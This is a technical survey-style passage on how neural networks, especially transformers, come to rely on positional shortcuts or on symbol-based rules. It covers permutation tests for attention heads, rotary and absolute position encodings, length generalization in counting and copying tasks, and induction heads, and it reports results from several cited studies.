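A purely positional solution therefore has a lower likelihood than one that reads the source symbols. There are 27 source strings of length three over A, B and C. Under the three rules, the target starts with a for 12 of them, with c for another 12 and with b for the remaining 3. A model that ignores the source symbols maximizes likelihood by predicting these frequencies, which give the correct first symbol a probability of at most 12/27, or 0.44. A model that reads the symbols can always give it probability 1.

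The next-symbol loss is essential because the prefix table alone would still allow several targets to score 1. Insertions and substitutions have to choose a symbol without seeing it, but the network computes the deletion output from that symbol's vector, after the symbol is known. For BAAC, a network could write a at the first source position, b at the second and c at the third. It would delete the source symbols before the chosen position and, after writing the symbol, delete the rest. Each of the one-letter targets a, b and c would then score 1 in the last cell. The network's next-symbol loss would be high, since its averaged prediction would be split between the three letters.

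Positional shortcuts remain possible in a less extreme form. A network can read the source symbols and still use position to decide which of them to read. Suppose that every training string starts with B and contains no two As in a row. The network can then ignore the first source symbol and copy the rest in lower case, so that the target symbol at index j always comes from the source symbol at index j + 1:

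| Source | Correct target | Target from copying by index |
|---|---|---|
| BAC | ac | ac |
| BCB | cb | cb |
| BACB | acb | acb |
| CAB | cab | ab |
| BAAC | ac | aac |

The copying network is always right on the first three strings, which could be in the training set, but fails on the last two, which could not. It drops the first letter of CAB because it skips the first symbol even when that symbol isn't a B, and it adds an extra a for BAAC because training never required it to treat two As as one run. Both networks can reach the highest possible likelihood on the training set, even though they must predict the next symbol without seeing it and their probabilities have a fixed total. A matching pair such as CAB and cab would be enough to distinguish the two networks.

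The model can also produce the correct target through a meaningless sequence of edit operations. "Poke" is pronounced P OW K, where OW is the vowel of "go". When Libovický and Fraser's context-free model is trained without an extra penalty on cells far from the table's diagonal, its most probable sequence for this word deletes the letters P, O and K, inserts the sound P, turns the silent E into OW and inserts the sound K. The pronunciation is correct, so an error rate based only on the output would not reveal the problem.

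## Telling a positional rule from a symbol rule

A network that copies by index agrees with one that follows the three toy rules on BAC, BCB and BACB, but not on CAB or BAAC. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, define this situation for any training set. The set has inputs x₁ to xₙ with outputs y₁ to yₙ, and further inputs xₙ₊₁ to xₖ stay out of training. Two rules C₁ and C₂ agree in training and diverge later if

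- C₁(xᵢ) = C₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training input, and
- C₁(xᵢ) ≠ C₂(xᵢ) for at least one held-out input.

The definition also covers the matching model, which takes a pair of strings and outputs their score. The three rules and the counting solution give different scores to the held-out pair BAAC and bb.

More than two rules always fit the training examples. Kharitonov and Chaabouni give the example of a function that maps 3 to 6. It could map 4 to 6 (a constant), 7 (adding 3) or 8 (doubling), and some function fits for any other value too. The designer of a test therefore has to choose which rules to compare and find an input on which they differ. For example, BCAB would not distinguish the two toy networks, because both turn it into cab.

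*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) made such a comparison with English questions. Networks learned to turn "the newts do see my yak" into "do the newts see my yak?" The intended rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, while a rival rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules fitted the training questions because the main verb's auxiliary always came first. The held-out questions came from sentences such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", where the intended rule moves "do" to the front and the rival moves "don't".

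The rival rule depends on word order, but it is not purely positional, since a network has to recognise auxiliaries to find the first one. Finding that two rules diverge does not show how much either relies on position, so measuring that reliance requires a different test.

### Shuffling the symbols

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define positional and symbolic behaviour by what happens when the symbols trade places. Their definitions apply to an attention head, one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a transformer layer. Let L(xₙ, n, xⱼ, j) be the match score, before the softmax, between the query from symbol vector xₙ at position n and the key from symbol vector xⱼ at position j. For every permutation π of the positions before the query, a head acts positionally on an input if

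L(xₙ, n, x_π(j), j) = L(xₙ, n, xⱼ, j)

and symbolically if

L(xₙ, n, xⱼ, π(j)) = L(xₙ, n, xⱼ, j).

(The published version of the positional equation has the query's index inside π, apparently by mistake. Later formulas in the paper use j.)

The definitions are easier to picture as a grid with a row for each symbol and a column for each position, where each cell holds the match score that the symbol would have at that position. The scores are equal within each column for a positional head, and within each row for a symbolic head. If both hold, every cell contains the same number and the head spreads its attention evenly.

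Urrutia and colleagues prove that this also holds approximately. The variance of the actual match scores is at most the mean squared change from replacing the symbol at a position plus the mean squared change from moving a symbol to a different position. The proof gets from one symbol's actual score to another's in two steps through the grid, one that changes only the symbol and one that changes only the position, so the actual scores can't differ much if neither step changes the score much.

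To measure real heads, they compare attention weights before and after a swap. Let v contain the weights at two positions before the symbols there trade places, and v′ the weights at the same positions afterwards. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The scores are weighted averages over swaps:

- positional score: the average of cos(v′, v)
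- symbolic score: the average of cos(v′, v with its two entries exchanged)

Each swap's weight is a softmax of the difference between the two entries of v, divided by a temperature τ, so swaps count most when the two symbols receive very different attention. The original version swaps blocks of text. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) restates it for single symbols, which lets a reader work through an example by hand.

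This example uses the string BAC and four invented heads, and ignores any attention from the query to itself. Three of the heads have a preferred target with a match score of 2.08, while all others score 0. The preferred target then gets 0.8 of the attention and the other two get 0.1 each. The table shows the weights at positions 1, 2 and 3 for BAC and after two of the swaps, with τ set to 0.1.

| Head attends to | BAC | ABC | CAB | Positional score | Symbolic score |
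|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B, but only at position 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| All positions evenly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

For the head that attends to position 1, swapping B and A leaves v at (0.8, 0.1), so the positional cosine is 1. The symbolic cosine compares (0.8, 0.1) with (0.1, 0.8) and is 0.16 / 0.65, or 0.25. Swapping B and C gives the same values. The remaining swap, between A and C, exchanges two symbols with equal attention, so both measures are 1 for every head. The weighting reduces this swap's share to less than 0.1% for the three heads with a preferred target.

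The first three of the four heads attend to BAC in exactly the same way and differ only under the swaps. The head that attends to B only at position 1 is neither positional nor symbolic, although it scores fairly high on both measures. A head can score high on both without attending evenly to the original string, so the weights are worth checking too.

The right stage for the shuffle depends on how the model encodes position. Under the definitions, the vectors move and the positions stay fixed, which suits rotary encoding because it applies position separately. With an absolute encoding, shuffling the vectors would carry the old positions along, and a head that read only the position part would wrongly count as symbolic. A fair test of Libovický and Fraser's context-free encoder would therefore rearrange the letters of the input string and rerun the whole model, much as Urrutia and colleagues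 rearrange the text of their prompts.

The type of attention a model uses is not enough to tell whether it follows a positional rule or a symbol rule. McCoy and colleagues distinguish location-based attention, which chooses where to attend without checking the source vectors, from content-based attention, which compares those vectors with the state of the decoder (the part of the network that writes the output). But the decoder's state can contain information about the source symbols, and the source vectors can contain information about position, so either type of attention could follow either rule.

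A single head may also follow a positional rule when the solution it belongs to follows a symbol rule. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what followed it. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes how it relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds the identity of the preceding symbol to each symbol's vector. That earlier head is purely positional because it always attends one place back, but the two heads together match symbols regardless of their position.

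For string editing, it is therefore natural to test the whole sequence of edit operations. Under the three toy rules, turning BAAC into ac takes delete, substitute, delete, substitute. Rearranging the source as BCAA changes the target to ca and the sequence to delete, substitute, substitute, delete. The counting solution uses substitute, substitute, delete, delete for both pairs.

### Source positions that follow from the output step

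A model can rely on position instead of the symbols only if position points to the right place in the source. In *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) state this as a condition on the task: the ideal source position i depends only on the output step t, so that i = f(t).

*Transducers with origin information* (2013) provides a formal setting for the output-step condition. A transducer is a function from strings to strings. With origin information, it also returns a map from each output position to the input position it came from. The condition holds when the same map works for every source string, apart from where the string ends.

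| Task | Target for 2 5 8 | Source position at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2 5 8 | t |
| Reverse | 8 5 2 | n + 1 − t, where n is the source length |
| Repeat every digit twice | 2 2 5 5 8 8 | t / 2, rounded up |
| Repeat by size of digit | 2 5 5 5 8 8 8 8 8 | depends on the digits |

Copying meets the condition directly. For reversal, the model needs the source length as well as the output step, unless it first reverses its encoded source. In that case, it reads position t of the reversed source at step t, so Ray Chowdhury and Caragea count reversal as meeting the condition.

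The last task in the table is designed to break the condition. Digits up to 3 appear once in the output, digits from 4 to 6 appear three times, and larger digits appear five times. At step 2, the correct source position is the second digit for 2 5 8 but the first digit for 4 5 8. The step and source length are the same for both strings, so no formula based on those two numbers can give the right position for both, and a model has to read the digits. If every digit were repeated the same number of times, as in the third row, the position would again follow from the step.

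In the restricted toy training set, where every string starts with B and has no two As in a row, the right source position is always t + 1. For CAB it is t, and for BAAC the C that produces the second output symbol is at position 4, not 3. A positional shortcut becomes available when a formula like t + 1 gives the right source position on the training strings but fails on other strings that the intended rule must cover. A designer who knows which source symbol produces each target symbol can check for this before training.

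The condition only concerns which source position the network reads. To copy by index, the network must still recognise the symbol at that position. If the condition fails within the training set, a network cannot fit the data by choosing source positions from the step alone, though it could still combine position with some other incomplete cue.

### Other reasons for the same errors

A network that has memorised whole outputs also fits its training set and fails elsewhere. Kharitonov and Chaabouni separate memorising from counting by training a network on a single pair, such as an input of ten a's and an output of ten b's. Given twelve a's, a network that has memorised the output still writes ten b's, while one that matches the length of the input writes twelve.

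In the toy problem, new strings with the same layout as the training strings distinguish memorising from copying by index. BCAB is not one of the three training strings, but like them it starts with B and has no two As in a row. Copying by index gives the correct output, cab, which is not among the three memorised outputs. A positional shortcut can therefore do well on new test strings if their layout resembles that of the training strings.

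Failure on long inputs is weak evidence of a positional shortcut, because attention weakens with length for symbolic heads too. In the four-head example, a lead of 2.08 in the match score gives the preferred symbol 0.8 of the attention among three symbols, 0.47 among ten, and 0.07 among a hundred. The calculation is the same whether the head attends to position 1 or to the only B in the string. Urrutia and colleagues (2026) note that this limit applies to both kinds of head whenever the match scores are bounded.

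The particular mistake a network makes is better evidence. A network that turns CAB into ab has made the error that copying by index produces, while one that turns it into ccc has made a different error. McCoy and colleagues had to make this distinction because most of their networks rarely produced the exact sentence that either rule called for, and instead cut sentences short or confused similar words. They therefore scored only the first word of each question, since "do" or "don't" was enough to identify the rule.

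Kharitonov and Chaabouni used a stricter measure, the share of training runs whose outputs match a rule on every held-out input. They point out that it misses imperfect generalisation. A run with one unrelated error counts for neither rule, even if all its other outputs match one of them.

Sometimes counting is the task itself. To write as many b's as there are a's, a network has to track how many symbols it has read, which McCoy and colleagues describe as equivalent to tracking their positions. Other counting tasks do not depend on position. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another, so that the prompt 2, 5 leads to 2, 3, 4, 5. A correct algorithm starts with the lower number and adds 1 to its latest output until it reaches the higher one, without ever comparing a source index with a target index.

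### When the intended rule uses position

The toy rule "delete B at the beginning" depends on position as well as on the letter. A network that ignored position would treat all Bs alike, so it would either delete the last letter of CAB or keep the first letter of BAC, while a network that used only position would delete the C of CAB. The rule needs something like the head that attends to B only at position 1, which scored 0.79 on both measures. Even with the start marker in the model of Cotterell and colleagues, the model still has to detect that the B comes directly after the marker.

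Urrutia and colleagues prove a similar result for finding the last occurrence of a symbol. The input is a list of symbols, each with a number attached, followed by one of the symbols as a query. The correct output is that symbol and the number attached to its last occurrence. In a one-layer, single-head model with no further processing of what the head retrieves, a head that solves the task cannot be purely positional or purely symbolic on any such input. A head with two rotary angles can solve it. One angle is zero and matches symbols regardless of distance, and the other favours later positions.

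They also describe a task in which position alone determines where to read. The input is a string followed by a number j, and the output is the symbol at position j. A one-layer model with a single symbolic head gives the same output for every ordering of the string, but reordering can change the correct answer, so the model fails the task. A purely positional head can solve it for strings of a given length.

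"Output the middle symbol" is harder to classify. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on four strings in which a single a or b stood between two equal blocks of a's or b's. With blocks of four, one string is aaaabaaaa, and its target output is b. A network could fit these strings by outputting either the middle symbol or the fifth symbol, but the two rules give different outputs for aaabaaa, where the middle symbol is b and the fifth is a. Both rules are positional, because shuffling the string does not change which position the output comes from, so the permutation test cannot show which one the designer intended.

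A symbol-based rule that outputs the rarer symbol, or the only symbol if the string contains just one, also fits all four strings. It agrees with the middle-symbol rule for blocks of any length, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni's held-out strings, which vary only in block length, cannot distinguish the two. A string such as abbbb can distinguish them, because its middle symbol is b and its rarer symbol is a. If the designer wants the middle symbol, the symbol-based rule is the shortcut.

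Repeated symbols can completely hide the difference between a positional rule and a symbol rule. Swapping two As in AAA leaves the string unchanged, so a shuffle can't show which rule is in use. If all the keys are identical, any head with rotary encoding acts positionally, because only the positions can make its match scores differ. *On Synthesis of Resynchronizers for Transducers* (2019) gives an example in which n a's become n b's. Each b may come from the a at the same position, or the b's may come from the a's in reverse order, and the input and output strings are the same either way.

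The toy problem contains a similar case. When AAA becomes a, the counting solution substitutes the first A and deletes the other two. A model that keeps the first A of each run and deletes the rest uses the same edit operations, so even a complete record of them would not show which solution produced them.

Plain copying reverses the usual roles of position and symbol. The positional rule, which copies the symbol at step t from source position t, is correct for every string. Zhou and colleagues point out that an induction head can also copy a string whose symbols are all different, by finding the latest output symbol in the source and writing the one that follows it. Both methods copy acdb correctly. On abac, the induction head has no unique next symbol after writing a, because one a in the source is followed by b and the other by c. If a designer wants a model to copy any string but trains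 it only on strings without repeats, the positional method is the intended rule and the symbol-based method is the shortcut.

Veitsman and colleagues found signs of this weakness in large language models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly, even with repeats. When they copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised placeholder Latin, errors began mainly at tokens that were followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. The correct next token then depends on the current token's position in the source, not just on which token it is.

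Using position is therefore a fault only relative to the intended rule. The permutation scores measure how much a head relies on position, and the output-step condition determines whether position is enough to find the right source symbol. Calling a solution a positional shortcut also requires a string on which it departs from the intended rule. If the designer only needs to transcribe strings that start with B and contain no two As in a row, copying by index is a correct solution to the toy problem.

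## How networks track position, and why this breaks on longer strings

A network that copies by index needs a signal that distinguishes the third symbol of a string from the fourth. Absolute or relative position encodings are the obvious source, but the signal can also come from the order in which the network processes symbols and from the need to end the output in the right place. All these sources can fail on strings longer than those in training, for different reasons.

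### Position without a position encoding

Transformers that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each symbol attend only to itself and earlier symbols. The first symbol can attend to one symbol, the second to two, and so on, so the mask treats positions differently even in a model without a position encoding.

A transformer can track position without position embeddings. Suppose a string consists of a start symbol followed by a run of a's, and the mask hides later symbols, so a head attends equally to the current symbol and all earlier ones. If the start symbol has the value 1 and each a has the value 0, the head outputs 1/2 at the first a, 1/3 at the second and 1/51 at the fiftieth. The rest of the network can convert this fraction into an index. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained transformers to label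 every symbol in a run of 50 with its place in the run. With a start symbol, even a one-layer model without a position encoding got every label right.

The same model could not label a 51st symbol correctly. One difficulty is that the fractions get closer together: 1/2 and 1/3 differ by 0.17, but 1/51 and 1/52 differ by 0.0004.

Without the start symbol, accuracy on runs of 50 was 2%, which is what a model gets by giving every symbol the same label. All the a's have the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Rotary encoding didn't help, because it changes only the queries and keys, which affect the weights but not the values.

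When the symbols differ, the mask can be enough to identify the first one, because only the first symbol's vector has nothing mixed in from other symbols. Chang and Bisk tested this on shuffled strings of up to ten different symbols, using a tiny one-layer transformer without a position encoding. Trained on strings of length 50, the model found the first symbol every time, even in strings of length 128. Without the mask, it found the first symbol in only 4% of strings of the training length and in none of the longer ones.

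A causal mask gives a transformer some information about position, but not always enough to apply the toy rule "delete B at the beginning". In BCB, the first B attends only to itself and the last B also attends to the C, so their vectors can differ. In BBC, which should become bc, both Bs attend only to Bs. A causal transformer without a start marker or position encoding therefore gives them the same vector and cannot delete one while keeping the other.

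A model that derives positions from the mask can even handle new distances better than one with an explicit position encoding. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained eight-layer models to copy ten symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 positions, then tested them on other delays. The strings always had 256 symbols, so no position in the test was new. The model without a position encoding did best on the new delays, and rotary encoding did worst. ALiBi, a relative encoding that lowers the match score in proportion to distance, came in between.

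A recurrent network can track position by adding 1 to a number in its running summary at every symbol. This count can grow without limit as long as the network keeps the old value in full, but some newer designs let old information fade. For example, if each step multiplies the stored number by 0.9 before adding 1, the result is 9.948 after 50 symbols and 9.954 after 51, and it never reaches 10.

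Learning when to write the end symbol can also lead a network to track position. In the restricted toy training set, where every source starts with B and has no two As in a row, the target is always one symbol shorter than the source. A network can therefore learn to stop once it has written one symbol fewer than the source contains. On BAAC it would write three symbols, although the correct target, ac, has two. If all the training targets had the same length, the network would only need to count output steps, and it would stop at that length on every longer string. Chang and Bisk's experiments do not test this effect, because their models label each input symbol and never write an end symbol.

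### Counting past the training length

Chang and Bisk trained their models on strings of 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 100, scoring only the positions beyond the fiftieth. To keep untrained position vectors from causing the failures, they numbered the positions of each string from a random starting point. They also began the count at a random number, so the first a after a starting number of 10 is labeled 11. The models therefore saw every label up to 100 in training, but never more than 50 a's in one string.

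Two other versions of the task reuse a small set of labels. One counts modulo 10, so 0 follows 9. The other keeps a separate count for each of ten symbols, none of which occurs more than ten times. The table gives each four-layer model's best accuracy (in %) on the longer strings across five runs.

| Model | Count from a random start | Count modulo 10 | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | 46.1 | 11.8 | 100 |
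| Transformer, sine and cosine waves | 48.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, learned absolute vectors | 51.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, one number per position | 83.8 | 12.1 | 98.2 |
| Transformer, rotary | 98.9 | 11.8 | 52.5 |
| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 | 100 | 100 | 72.9 |
| Mamba | 97.5 | 16.6 | 97.0 |
| RWKV | 93.8 | 12.8 | 100 |

The LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s with gates that control what it keeps, was the only model to extend all three kinds of counting perfectly to longer strings, and it needed only one layer. S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent designs that process a whole training string in parallel. This requires a simpler state update than the older networks use, and Chang and Bisk suspect that the simpler update is why the newer designs count less reliably.

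No position encoding was best at every task. Rotary encoding did well at counting from a random start but poorly at keeping separate counts, where attention should depend only on the symbols' identities. To count modulo 10, a transformer can find the first symbol and subtract its position from the current position. Without a start symbol, rotary models can't find the first symbol in a run of identical ones, and they failed even on the training strings. With a start symbol, they fitted the training strings perfectly but reached only 41.6% on longer ones.

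When Chang and Bisk trained the same four-layer model with rotary encoding on strings of 50 and tested it on strings of 200, accuracy fell to 22.1%. When they trained it on strings of 25 and tested it on strings of 200, accuracy was 11.4%. The earlier 98.9% therefore does not show that the model had learned to count without limit. Reporting the best of five runs also overstates how well some models typically do. Mamba's best run at counting from a random start reached 97.5%, but its median was 51.7%.

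The transformers lacked experience with large counts. In another version of the task, training also included runs of up to 100 b's, while runs of a's still stopped at 50. Four-layer transformers with rotary encoding or no encoding then labelled runs of 100 a's perfectly, while those with learned absolute vectors reached 69.3%.

### Why untrained position vectors fail

Without random starting points, learned absolute vectors have a more basic problem. Let pⱼ be the vector for position j, counting from 0, and suppose the longest training string has 16 symbols. Only p₀ to p₁₅ ever enter the calculation of the training loss ℒ, so

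∂ℒ/∂pⱼ = 0 for every j ≥ 16.

Gradient descent therefore never adjusts the later vectors to suit the task. The only thing that can change them is weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step:

pⱼ ← (1 − ηλ) pⱼ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If λ is 0, the vector keeps its random initial value; otherwise, it shrinks towards 0. Either way, it contains no information about the task.

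A network that counts with such vectors would make errors as soon as positions exceeded the training range. Suppose it reads each index from one number in the position vector, and weight decay has reduced that number to 0 for all positions absent from training. In cell (18, 5) of the prefix table, it would read 18 as 0, compare 0 with 5, and insert a symbol where the counting solution deletes one.

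Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, tested the effect on fixed-offset retrieval. The input is a string of random symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the output is the symbol K places before the last one. They trained a one-layer, single-head transformer on strings of 8 to 16 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 48. With K = 1 and learned absolute vectors, accuracy was 1.00 at the training lengths but about 0.07 on longer strings, where guessing gives 0.05. With rotary encoding, accuracy was still 0.83 at length 48.

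This task is meant to be solved by position, since the correct output is the symbol K places before the end. The absolute model used positional information, as intended, but could not apply it to longer strings. Its failure is therefore not evidence about whether networks tend to learn positional shortcuts rather than symbol rules.

On longer strings, the absolute head kept attending to a place inside the training range. With K = 2 and strong weight decay, it settled close to position 13, which is the target in a string of 16 symbols, but in a string of 48 the target is at position 45. Singh and colleagues tried to repair the trained model by stretching the table of position vectors, reusing the last trained vector or rescaling the indices, but accuracy stayed at 0.05 to 0.06.

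Singh and colleagues trained a larger model, a two-layer, four-head transformer, to output at every position the symbol three places earlier. With absolute position vectors, accuracy was 0.66 at length 24, 0.51 at 32 and 0.37 at 48. These figures are close to the share of positions within the first 16, because the model was still correct on those and guessed at the rest. With rotary encoding, accuracy was 1.00 even at length 48.

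### What a rotary head carries over

If Rₙ is the rotation that rotary encoding applies at position n, the match score between a query q at position n and a key k at position t is, before scaling,

(Rₙq)ᵀ(Rₜk) = qᵀRₜ₋ₙk

because rotating back by n steps and forward by t steps is the same as rotating by t − n steps. The length of the string does not appear in the formula. If the score is highest two places back in strings of 16, it is also highest two places back in strings of 48, unless one of the greater distances that are now available scores even higher. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, attention peaked at the right distance in every run and at every length.

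They also worked out how the trained heads pick the distance. The keys of all the symbols had a large component in common. For K = 2 and K = 3, the queries had nearly the same component, rotated by K steps, so the two lined up K places back. At s places from the target, this shared part of the match score is proportional to

g(s) = Σ pᵢ cos(sθᵢ)

where the θᵢ are the rotary angles per position and the pᵢ are weights that sum to 1. At the target, s is 0 and every cosine is 1. Elsewhere the cosines disagree, so their weighted average is lower.

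This fixes where attention peaks, but the peak still shrinks as the string gets longer. Singh and colleagues fitted the target's share of attention at length L with 1 / (α + c(L − 1)), where α and c are constants. For K = 1, the fitted share falls from 0.87 at length 16 to 0.54 at length 48. For K = 2, it falls only from 0.86 to 0.73, and accuracy stayed at 1.00. The drop in accuracy to 0.83 therefore came from K = 1, where the share shrank fastest.

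Relative position encoding is not enough by itself. When Singh and colleagues removed the softmax and used the raw match scores as weights, a rotary head reached an accuracy of 0.96 at length 16 but 0.07 at length 48, because training had constrained the scores only at the distances that occur in short strings. ALiBi's penalty always favours nearer symbols, so its accuracy was about 0.97 with K = 1 but no higher than 0.13 with K = 2.

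### Distances that change with the string

In fixed-offset retrieval, the distance to the target is the same in every string. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, analyse what happens when this distance varies. They consider one relative head whose match scores depend only on distance, and assume that the scores are highest at a single distance, c. Wherever the string extends at least c places back, the head attends to the symbol at distance c, regardless of the string's length. The head therefore generalizes to longer strings only if the task requires the same distance almost everywhere.

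Copying does not meet this requirement. In abcabc, each symbol in the second half comes from three places back, but in abcdefabcdef, it comes from six. A head that has learned to attend three places back will attend to the wrong position throughout the second half of the longer string. Reversal is harder still because the distance varies within a single string. In abccba, the last three symbols come from 1, 3 and 5 places back.

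Copying meets Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's condition that the output step determines the source position, so position alone is enough to solve it. But a relative head locates a source symbol by its distance from the symbol being written, and that distance grows with the length of the string.

Han and colleagues tested the theory on 35 combinations of encoding and task, training small transformers on strings of up to 20 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 80. Before training the transformers, they fitted a purely positional head to each combination and computed how often it would find the right position in longer strings. This score perfectly separated the six combinations that later worked on longer strings from the 29 that did not. At length 60, a one-layer rotary model found the symbol five places back with 1.00 accuracy but copied with only 0.10 accuracy, compared with about 0.08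 for guessing.

Networks with absolute position vectors showed the reverse pattern, doing well when the target was at a fixed position. When they reused the last trained vector for all later positions, they found the first symbol of the string with an accuracy of 1.00 and the previous symbol with an accuracy of 0.08. The first position has a trained vector however long the string is.

The impossibility result for copying and reversal is narrower than it may sound:

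- It requires a single highest score. A score that keeps rising with distance always selects the farthest symbol available, which is enough to find the first symbol at any length. Sine and cosine waves can even produce a score that rises for 8,833 positions and copies correctly at a length of 17,665.
- It covers one head in one layer. Han and colleagues note that two heads can copy in a single layer if one of them matches symbols.
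- It leaves out tasks in which the symbols determine where to read. That excludes sorting and addition, and also the three toy rules, because the source of each output symbol depends on which earlier symbols the rules deleted.

Larger models escaped some of the limits. With two layers and four heads, a model using ALiBi found the previous symbol with an accuracy of 1.00, up from 0.18 with one head. Copying accuracy with rotary embeddings rose only from 0.10 to 0.14.

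The theory also doesn't guarantee that training will find a head that works. For the previous-symbol task, sine and cosine waves allow a head that is right at every length, but the head Han and colleagues found by fitting was right at only 45% of the new positions at length 60 and 34% at length 128.

### Jumping by number and by letter

In their 2026 paper, Urrutia and colleagues compared a task that needs position with one that needs symbols. In the number task, each number tells the model how many places to jump back, and the answer is the first letter it lands on. In the string

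a b c d 3 1 2

the final 2 leads to the 3, and the 3 leads to b. In the letter task, every symbol is a pair, and the second letter of one pair is the first letter of the next pair to visit. In

a4 b3 c2 d1 eb fa ge

the final ge leads to eb, which leads to b3, and the answer is b3.

They trained a 12-layer transformer with rotary encoding and one head per layer on each task, using strings of 17 symbols that needed one to four jumps. Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic by the permutation scores. The heads had three roles:

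- Indexing heads are positional. At a number, they attend that many places back and copy what they find, but only if it is a letter.
- Retrieval heads are symbolic. They find the earlier pair whose first letter matches and copy it.
- Reflexive heads pass a symbol on unchanged to the next layer. They could work either way, but in the trained models they were symbolic.

The model needed both indexing and reflexive heads for the number task but used only symbolic heads for the letter task. In the number example, one indexing layer replaces the 3 with b, since b is three places back. The next layer copies that b to the final position, two places further on, and the reflexive heads keep it there. Each extra jump needs another indexing layer, and the model learned the one-jump strings first and the four-jump strings last. In the letter task, it learned strings with one to four jumps at about the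 same time.

Urrutia and colleagues then lengthened the strings by adding symbols in front, which left the path to the answer unchanged. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, or 50 times the training length, but the number model hardly generalized to longer strings.

Neither task gave the models a choice of rule, since Urrutia and colleagues prove that a purely symbolic head cannot do the indexing and a purely positional head cannot do the retrieval. The number model relied on position because its task requires it. Its failure shows that a positional mechanism can fail even when the rule is right, and a positional shortcut that used the same mechanism would have the same weakness.

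To explain the gap, Urrutia and colleagues built an indexing head and a retrieval head by hand, each with one rotary angle θ, and calculated the largest possible lead of the best match score over the second best in a string of length n. For the indexing head, the lead is at most 2π²/n². As n grows, some multiple of θ comes closer to a full turn, so a wrong position scores almost as high as the right one. For the retrieval head, the lead is at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ), where ω is 2π divided by the alphabet size. With eight letters and the small angle of 0.0027 radians they took from the trained letter model, the limits at length 100 are 0.002 for indexing and 0.13 for retrieval.

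These limits apply to the hand-built heads, not to the trained models. With the same values, the limit for retrieval reaches 0 at a length of about 291, but the trained letter model was still above 90% at length 850.

The choice of angles may explain why the number model failed while Singh and colleagues' rotary heads, which also had to look a familiar number of places back, succeeded. In three of the first four layers of the number model, the average angle was about 0.87 radians per position. At that angle, 29 positions make almost exactly four full turns, so in a head using only that angle, a symbol 29 places before the target would get 99.98% of the target's score. The training strings were too short to contain such a symbol. A head that combines many angles avoids near-ties like this. Singh and colleagues found that when all the angles are weighted equally, positions four or more places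 from the target get at most about 75% of its score.

Large language models show a similar gap. Urrutia and colleagues gave one-jump versions of both tasks to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Numbers, length 12 | Numbers, length 32 | Numbers, length 100 | Letters, length 12 | Letters, length 32 | Letters, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
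| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The comparison somewhat favours letters, because Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16 and set no such condition for numbers. Two of the three models were already weak on numbers at length 12, so part of the gap comes from difficulty with the task itself rather than with longer strings. GPT-5.4 gives the cleanest comparison, since it started at 0.96 or above on both tasks and lost most of its accuracy on numbers but not on letters.

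## What decides which solution training finds

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task simple enough to work out by hand what the first updates of gradient descent do. In this task, a positional shortcut and a symbol-based solution, an induction head, both fit all the training strings, but making those strings more varied can move a network from the shortcut to the induction head.

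### Copying what followed a trigger

Each string contains a special symbol, the trigger, twice. The network reads up to the second trigger and must output the symbol that followed the first one. Everything else is random filler. If there are ℓ₁ filler symbols before the first trigger and ℓ₂ between the answer and the second trigger, the answer is at position ℓ₁ + 2 and the second trigger is at position ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 3.

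In the training strings the two gaps always have the same length. With T as the trigger and gaps of 3, a string could be

k d m T q f a c T

The second trigger is at position 9 and the answer, q, is at position 5. An induction head finds q because it comes after the earlier T. A positional shortcut finds q by adding 1 to the second trigger's position and halving the result, which gives 5. This formula works for every string with equal gaps.

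The test strings have unequal gaps. With gaps of 1 and 5, the same symbols could be arranged as

k T q d m f a c T

The second trigger is still at position 9, but q is now at position 3. The induction head still outputs q, while the shortcut reads position 5 and outputs m. Both strings have nine symbols, so the error can't be explained by untrained position vectors or by attention weakening in long strings.

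### What the first gradient steps strengthen

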